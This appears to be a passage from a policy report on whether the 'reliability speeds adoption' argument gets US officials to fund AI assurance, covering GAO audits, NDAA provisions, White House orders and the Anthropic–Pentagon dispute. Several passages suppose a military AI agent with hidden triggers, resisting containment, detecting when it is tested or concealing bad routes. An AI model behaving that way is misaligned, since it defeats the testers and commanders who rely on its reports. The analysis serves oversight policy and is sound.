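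Publishing test scores creates a separate problem because it reveals how strong a country's systems are. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, states that discover a wide gap between them may compete less, while states that discover they are close may cut corners to win. Publishing a test method helps a rival check its own systems but doesn't reveal how well American ones performed. Where officials can separate the two, they have good reason to publish the methods and be more careful with the scores.

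### If adoption is happening anyway

Advocates can answer much of this by saying that armed forces are adopting AI regardless, so assurance makes adoption more careful but very little faster. If so, the example at the start of this section should compare the army after the research with what it would have been without the research, rather than with the army before it. If a speed-first policy would have taken the army to 90,000 missions anyway, at the old rate of one failure in 1,000, it would have had 90 failures. With the research, it has 100,000 missions and 20 failures. The research added only 10,000 missions, far too few to cancel a fivefold drop in the failure rate.

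Good evidence supports this reply as far as the number of users is concerned. Maven spread without public proof that it was accurate, and most of the delays in fielding newer AI have little to do with reliability. Stafford and colleagues' model also supports the reply, because in it safety research reduces total risk when states would use their most powerful systems anyway.

But the more successfully advocates defend premise 4 with this reply, the weaker premise 1 becomes. If the army will use AI with or without assurance, an official who cares only about adoption has little reason to fund assurance.

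Advocates can avoid some of this conflict by distinguishing how widely AI is used from how much people let it do unchecked. Distrust seems to limit unchecked use much more than it limits how widely AI is used. An official then still has something to gain from assurance, but that gain comes from removing human checks, which is where extra use is most dangerous.

An army could test the reply when it introduces the convoy agent. It could give the agent to 20 divisions, with ten chosen at random to receive the improved version, its test results and monitoring. After a year, it could compare how many missions each group planned with the agent, how many orders went out without a human check, and how many dangerous orders the agent produced. If both groups used the agent about equally but the ten with the improved version had fewer dangerous orders, the reply would be right about that agent. It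 would be wrong if unchecked orders in those ten divisions grew by a larger factor than the rate of dangerous orders fell. The army would have to count near misses, because 20 divisions would probably not see enough disasters in a year to compare.

Such a trial could not show how a rival would respond. To learn that, analysts could check whether Chinese military writers begin to cite American progress on reliability as a reason to hurry, as they already cite the capability gap. They could also watch the areas where governments still hold back from using AI, especially fully autonomous weapons and nuclear command. If a government dropped a requirement for human approval in one of these areas because a system had done well in tests, that would count against the reply even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

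## Whether officials are persuaded and what they then fund

An adviser who can answer all these objections still has to get the official to fund something. According to premise 5, officials who accept the adoption argument fund the work that premise 3 requires, such as searching for hidden triggers or developing monitors that can contain an agent that resists.

The more an official gives up to act on the argument, the stronger the evidence that he is persuaded by it. Suppose the adviser briefs a general about the convoy agent, and the general agrees. He can put "trusted AI" into his next speech, which requires no sacrifice. He can give an office the power to reject convoy agents that fail its tests, which means giving up some control over his own schedule. Or he can move $5 million from the truck budget to research and justify the cut to whoever runs the trucks.

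The adviser could misread even the $5 million. The general may have planned to spend it anyway, or he may spend it on better road data, which improves the agent's plans without revealing anything about its aims. It is also hard to tell whether officials were persuaded by the argument or already accepted it when they were appointed. Avril Haines, for example, made the argument in 2020 as a former official and became Director of National Intelligence the next year.

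An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask 300 officials who handle budgets to divide an imaginary $100 million among lines of safety research. A third of the officials would first read the adoption argument, a third would read a warning about catastrophe, and a control group would read nothing. If premise 5 is right, officials who read the adoption argument should give more than the control group to research on hidden triggers, monitoring and tests for deception. If they give more only to calibration and instruction following, the argument persuades officials to pay for adoption alone. Lushenko measured officers' trust in AI systems and their support for them, but did not ask where they would put research money.

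What officials have written, set up and paid for since 2022 is less tidy evidence, because nobody assigned the arguments at random.

### Familiar words with a new meaning

The Pentagon was early to adopt the language of the argument that AI must be reliable before it can be adopted, and made it official doctrine in its 2022 strategy. The fullest account of what followed is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. It describes "Responsible AI" as the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, "with a goal of speeding AI adoption".

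The Pentagon kept the term "Responsible AI" in its January 2026 strategy but changed its meaning. According to GAO, it now means using models free from any supplier's usage policy that might limit lawful military applications. If the convoy agent's maker forbade customers to use it to blockade a city, that restriction would count against the agent under the new strategy, however well it plans. The same restriction would hardly have affected whether the agent counted as responsible in 2022.

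In a speech at SpaceX that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also made the strategy's comparison between "imperfect alignment" and the risk of moving too slowly, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. He had considered alignment but found it less important than speed.

An official can reason this way without being careless. Suppose that a month of extra testing deprives the army of planning worth $1 million and lowers the chance of losing a $20 million convoy by two percentage points. The testing is worth $400,000, less than the lost planning, so the army should field the agent now. But if the same month of testing also lowered the chance of a $1 trillion war by one in 10,000, it would be worth another $100 million, and the army should wait. Hegseth's comparison is plausible for lost convoys, but for catastrophes it depends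 on very small probabilities that testers can hardly measure.

In June the White House made assurance one of four "pillars" of its policy on AI for national security, beside adoption, adaptation and accountability. EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in the same memorandum. Whether it paid more than that to reliability depends on what agencies do with the orders that came with the pillars. Those orders had deadlines of 90 or 120 days:

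| What the White House ordered | Due in 2026 | Whether the public will see it |
|---|---|---|
| Update to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Not specified, though the current version is public |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Not specified |
| Plan for computing power, including an AI test range | 3 September | Not specified |
| Faster buying of advanced models from several suppliers | 3 October | Not specified |
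| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | 3 October | After review by White House officials |
| Standard methods for test and evaluation | 3 October | After review, "where appropriate" |

The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new Directive 3000.09 by late November. It may have a good reason for taking longer. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the present definitions while people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The wording matters because it determines which weapons need the special review.

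Outsiders cannot easily check whether some other products have been delivered. Officials could meet the deadline for test methods by sending a classified draft to the White House, and a commander in an ordinary division might not see it for years. Agencies also had to speed up their buying by the same day that the common test methods were due, so they had to redesign procurement before they knew how they would test what they bought.

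The order on research is the closest match to premise 5. The White House told agencies to "prioritize" research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability "in fulfillment of mission requirements". A search for concealed aims could qualify, since a model with its own aims is hard to steer or control, but someone would first have to call it a mission requirement. The whole memorandum is also subject to the availability of appropriations, so agencies would have to fund this research from their existing budgets unless Congress gave them more money.

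One White House order directs defence and intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology by sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and strengthening the security of data centres. This would help to protect model weights, and so help prevent catastrophe, even if it didn't make soldiers trust AI more. The order's stated aim is to secure American technology, including against "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone trains a copy from a model's answers. To win support for this kind of work, an adviser may do better to talk about theft than about adoption.

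### Offices that advise

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, is supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. Military Times, reporting on the audit, notes that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. At that time the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department, or 126 for each member of the division, and there would still be about 38 each if all ten posts were filled.

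The Pentagon leaves most of the work of inspecting AI uses to the armed services and defence agencies, so the division does not have to inspect every use itself. The services and agencies also have to find the staff and money for this work. That makes total spending on assurance hard to calculate, and it lets each service decide how much weight to give the reliability argument when assurance competes with ships or fuel for money.

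By April 2026 the Pentagon had finished 35 of the 64 efforts listed in its 2022 strategy, including appointing people to lead the work in its various organisations. But a council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told the auditors that the division had been busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI and material on managing AI risks across government. Some of the safety work was therefore neglected because there were too few people to do all of it.

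The parent office has also moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 its head reported directly to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second most senior official, but the under secretary for research and engineering now oversees the office. That may help it work with scientists, but a commander who disagrees with its advice now has one more official to appeal to. Staff told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during the restructuring.

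In 2025 the Pentagon also cut its main office for operational testing. This probably matters more than the vacancies do for a rule that AI must pass testing before adoption, because operational testers can judge a system independently of the people who build and buy it. With fewer testers, the convoy agent would take longer to approve even though it is no less reliable, and the delay would give an impatient official a good reason to waive the rule.

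The auditors also surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI project. According to KJZZ, six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, as a careful team should. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects can't represent more than 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But an army would need monitoring to notice that its convoy agent had begun to favour one highway, and monitoring is easier to design early than to add later.

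Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, explained that the principles came in a memo, not a department instruction. Project officials understood that the principles were important, but they were not rules, so they gave nobody grounds to stop a team that ignored them. They could still help a team that wanted to build the convoy agent well.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter, with defined roles and regular meetings, and address the division's staffing. One reason it gave for the staffing recommendation was that the Pentagon could then make better progress on accelerating AI. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the audit came out. Carrying out both would not give the council or the division the power to reject a system.

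Commenting on the audit, Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This is the adoption argument in brief, and it shows how the argument can fail to influence spending. If the two are the same, an official who already has effective AI can reasonably believe that he has paid for responsible AI as well. Daniels himself wants more, including rigorous testing and soldiers who understand when not to leave a decision to a machine.

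In a letter of 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons worried that agencies had put acceleration and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. They took the older approach and treated speed and safety as competing goals, while the auditors had presented safety as a way to gain speed. The auditors got an agreement, but they had also asked for much less than the senators did.

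### What Congress has offered

Congress affects military AI through two annual laws. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and can create offices and duties, while a separate appropriations act provides the money. Congress can therefore adopt an adviser's proposal in the authorization act without funding it.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 contained the clearest success so far for people worried about advanced AI. It ordered senior Pentagon officials to form a steering committee on advanced AI and artificial general intelligence. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a commentary for LawAI, that the committee must produce a strategy with guardrails to preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse, and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. These duties go well beyond whether commanders are satisfied with a particular system.

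In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped shape both the House and Senate versions of the provision. It also says that the United States "will not fall behind in adopting the new technology". If the group's account of its own influence is right, this is decent evidence that concern about advanced AI can get into law alongside a promise about adoption.

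But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. The deadline for setting it up was 1 April. Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of it by the end of June, but the Pentagon did not have to announce it. They worry that the committee's senior members will hand the work to subordinates who draft something acceptable and leave the hard disagreements for later. They also note that Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the committee in March, and think steady interest from even a few members of Congress could keep it going.

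The same law created a team to develop a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Congress required performance standards but did not specify how good a model must be. The framework is due in June 2027, about 18 months after the law passed, and the assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. If a supplier releases a new model every three months and the Pentagon adopts each within 30 days, the Pentagon will have put about six generations into service before the framework is due.

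The law counts an AI system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. The number of users is a sensible measure of adoption but a poor guide to how much harm a system could do, since some of the most powerful systems might have few users, as Basumallik and colleagues point out. For example, a convoy agent in one division might have 40 users, so the Pentagon would not have to assess it under this rule, even if it could send ammunition to a border by itself.

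Congress was more specific about security. It required a framework to protect against insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and told the Pentagon to apply it to contractors who develop or host AI. The Pentagon must weigh the framework's benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Given the January strategy, Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favour speed unless Congress checks its reasoning.

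Congress has also treated slow testing as a problem. According to Lawfare, the 2026 law set up an alternative path for testing new software, to "enhance agility". *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate bills for the following year. Their proposals on testing include improving that path and creating a register of public and private test facilities, meant to speed up trials of new technology. A division that waits a year for a test range would benefit from the register, but neither measure would establish which test results should keep its convoy agent out of use.

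The proposal in the 2027 bills that best fits premise 3 came from a House subcommittee. Its draft, published by the House Armed Services Committee, would create a programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* calls it the first of its kind. If one division's agent sent trucks towards a destroyed bridge and an officer stopped them, the other divisions could learn about it, and analysts could count near misses instead of waiting for disasters. The programme would not delay deployment, which ought to make it easy for officials to accept.

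In mid-November, it was still undecided whether any of this would become law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that both defence bills for 2027 were unresolved after elections that will give Democrats control of both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle them at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Otherwise the Pentagon may spend a year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly extends existing spending and usually prevents new programmes from starting. New research on reliability would then have to wait or be funded from existing programmes.

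The administration's requests for adopting AI include $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Carchidi's proposal for more reliable kinds of AI would cost $1.5 billion over five years, or $300 million a year, which is about 0.65 per cent of the infrastructure request. Testers are short of computing power and could use some of the infrastructure too, but testing can't be the main reason for a request that large.

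The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends nearly $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request. It lists munitions, drones, missile defence, shipbuilding and several other priorities for the extra money. The list does not include AI assurance, but it is not meant to be complete, and a bill of more than $1 trillion could fund assurance elsewhere.

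### Anthropic's refusal

The argument was put to a harder test in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the company's limits on the use of Claude. The dispute was about who could set such limits, but Anthropic in effect applied premise 1 to its own product. It ruled out fully autonomous warfare partly because it considered current AI too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human.

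The Pentagon had a serious case against letting suppliers add their own conditions. Congress, the courts and the chain of command already decide what American forces may do, and voters can remove the people at the top but not the head of a software company. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must also normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander might have to check a contract during a battle, and a company that could refuse one mission might refuse another. The White House made this concern part of its assurance policy in June.

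This case is stronger on authority than on reliability. An attack can be lawful even if a model cannot carry it out dependably, just as the commander may lawfully send trucks over a bridge that cannot hold them. Approval by three officials is useful only if they have good evidence about the weapon, and the developer of a commercial model holds much of the evidence about it.

Anthropic reportedly offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable. If so, the company was not yet allowing the military to use Claude in this way but was offering to help make that use possible. An official who accepted premise 5 would have had good reason to take up the offer. This account reflects Anthropic's side, however, and a refusal would not prove that the Pentagon cared little about reliability, because officials might not have wanted to depend further on a company they were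 fighting.

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and brought in more suppliers for its most secret networks. Having more suppliers weakens any single company's ability to block adoption by refusing to supply a model. A refusal by the only supplier would leave the Pentagon without a model, but if one of eight refuses, the other seven can compete for the work. Those suppliers also know what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

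The White House later ordered agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. Agency heads may make exceptions for up to a year, and must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days. A supplier of unreliable AI could lose its contract under this order, because reliability is part of the policy. But it is much easier to prove that a company has refused a request than that its model fails too often, especially when nobody has set an acceptable failure rate.

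### How gates and aids have fared

Officials have readily accepted the argument but provided little staff or money to act on it. The Pentagon wrote a strategy with 64 efforts but left most posts in the responsible division empty. Congress created a committee on advanced AI but gave it no budget. The White House ordered reliability research but left Congress to fund it. These measures were easy to announce, but carrying them out requires people and funding year after year.

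Gates have fared worse, but some narrow ones remain, and the Pentagon created a new one in 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It requires programmers to treat AI-written code as unverified, and it requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that matters for safety or security. If an AI tool rewrote the part of the convoy agent that checks whether a bridge is standing, a person would have to review and approve the change before it went in.

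In that instruction, titled "Accelerated Mission Software", the Pentagon praises AI for adding speed and quality. The rule applies to a specific act, so no one has to decide whether AI in general is safe enough. It also uses reviewers that most software teams already have and needs no new appropriation. An adviser who wants to require reliability before adoption could learn from this.

The review requirement for autonomous weapons has lasted longer, but the deputy secretary can waive it for an "urgent military need". Since the 2026 law, Basumallik and colleagues report, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days and give its reasons in an unclassified notice. Congress therefore learns of a waiver after it has been granted, and possibly after the weapon has been used in combat. Still, the deputy secretary may grant fewer waivers knowing that each must be explained.

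Control of testing can also pass to the people it is supposed to restrain. On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The Senate's version of the 2027 authorisation act would give a similar command its own budget and authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside the command would know the drones and their missions well, but they would work for a general whose success depended on fielding those drones.

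An adviser who wanted a gate for the convoy agent might therefore ask the general to sign this sentence: "No version of the convoy agent may send a movement order without an officer's approval until testers who do not report to the programme have tried that version against jammed radios and false road reports and certified that it met the failure limit set before the trial." It specifies the act, the testers and the evidence, and it requires somebody to choose a limit. The general may refuse to sign because he can see what he would lose. If he signs but has no testers to spare, certification is delayed for months, and his successor asks for a waiver. The rule would also give false comfort about anything the trial did not cover, including an agent that can tell when it is being tested.

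The version framed as an aid could read: "Provide $5 million this year to find out why the convoy agent chooses its routes and how it fails under jamming, so that the division can use it with confidence by spring." The general would probably sign this version the same day. The programme might then spend the money on road data and a clearer display, because those improve the plans soonest. If the researchers found in March that the agent sometimes concealed a bad route, the wording would not require anyone to change the spring date.
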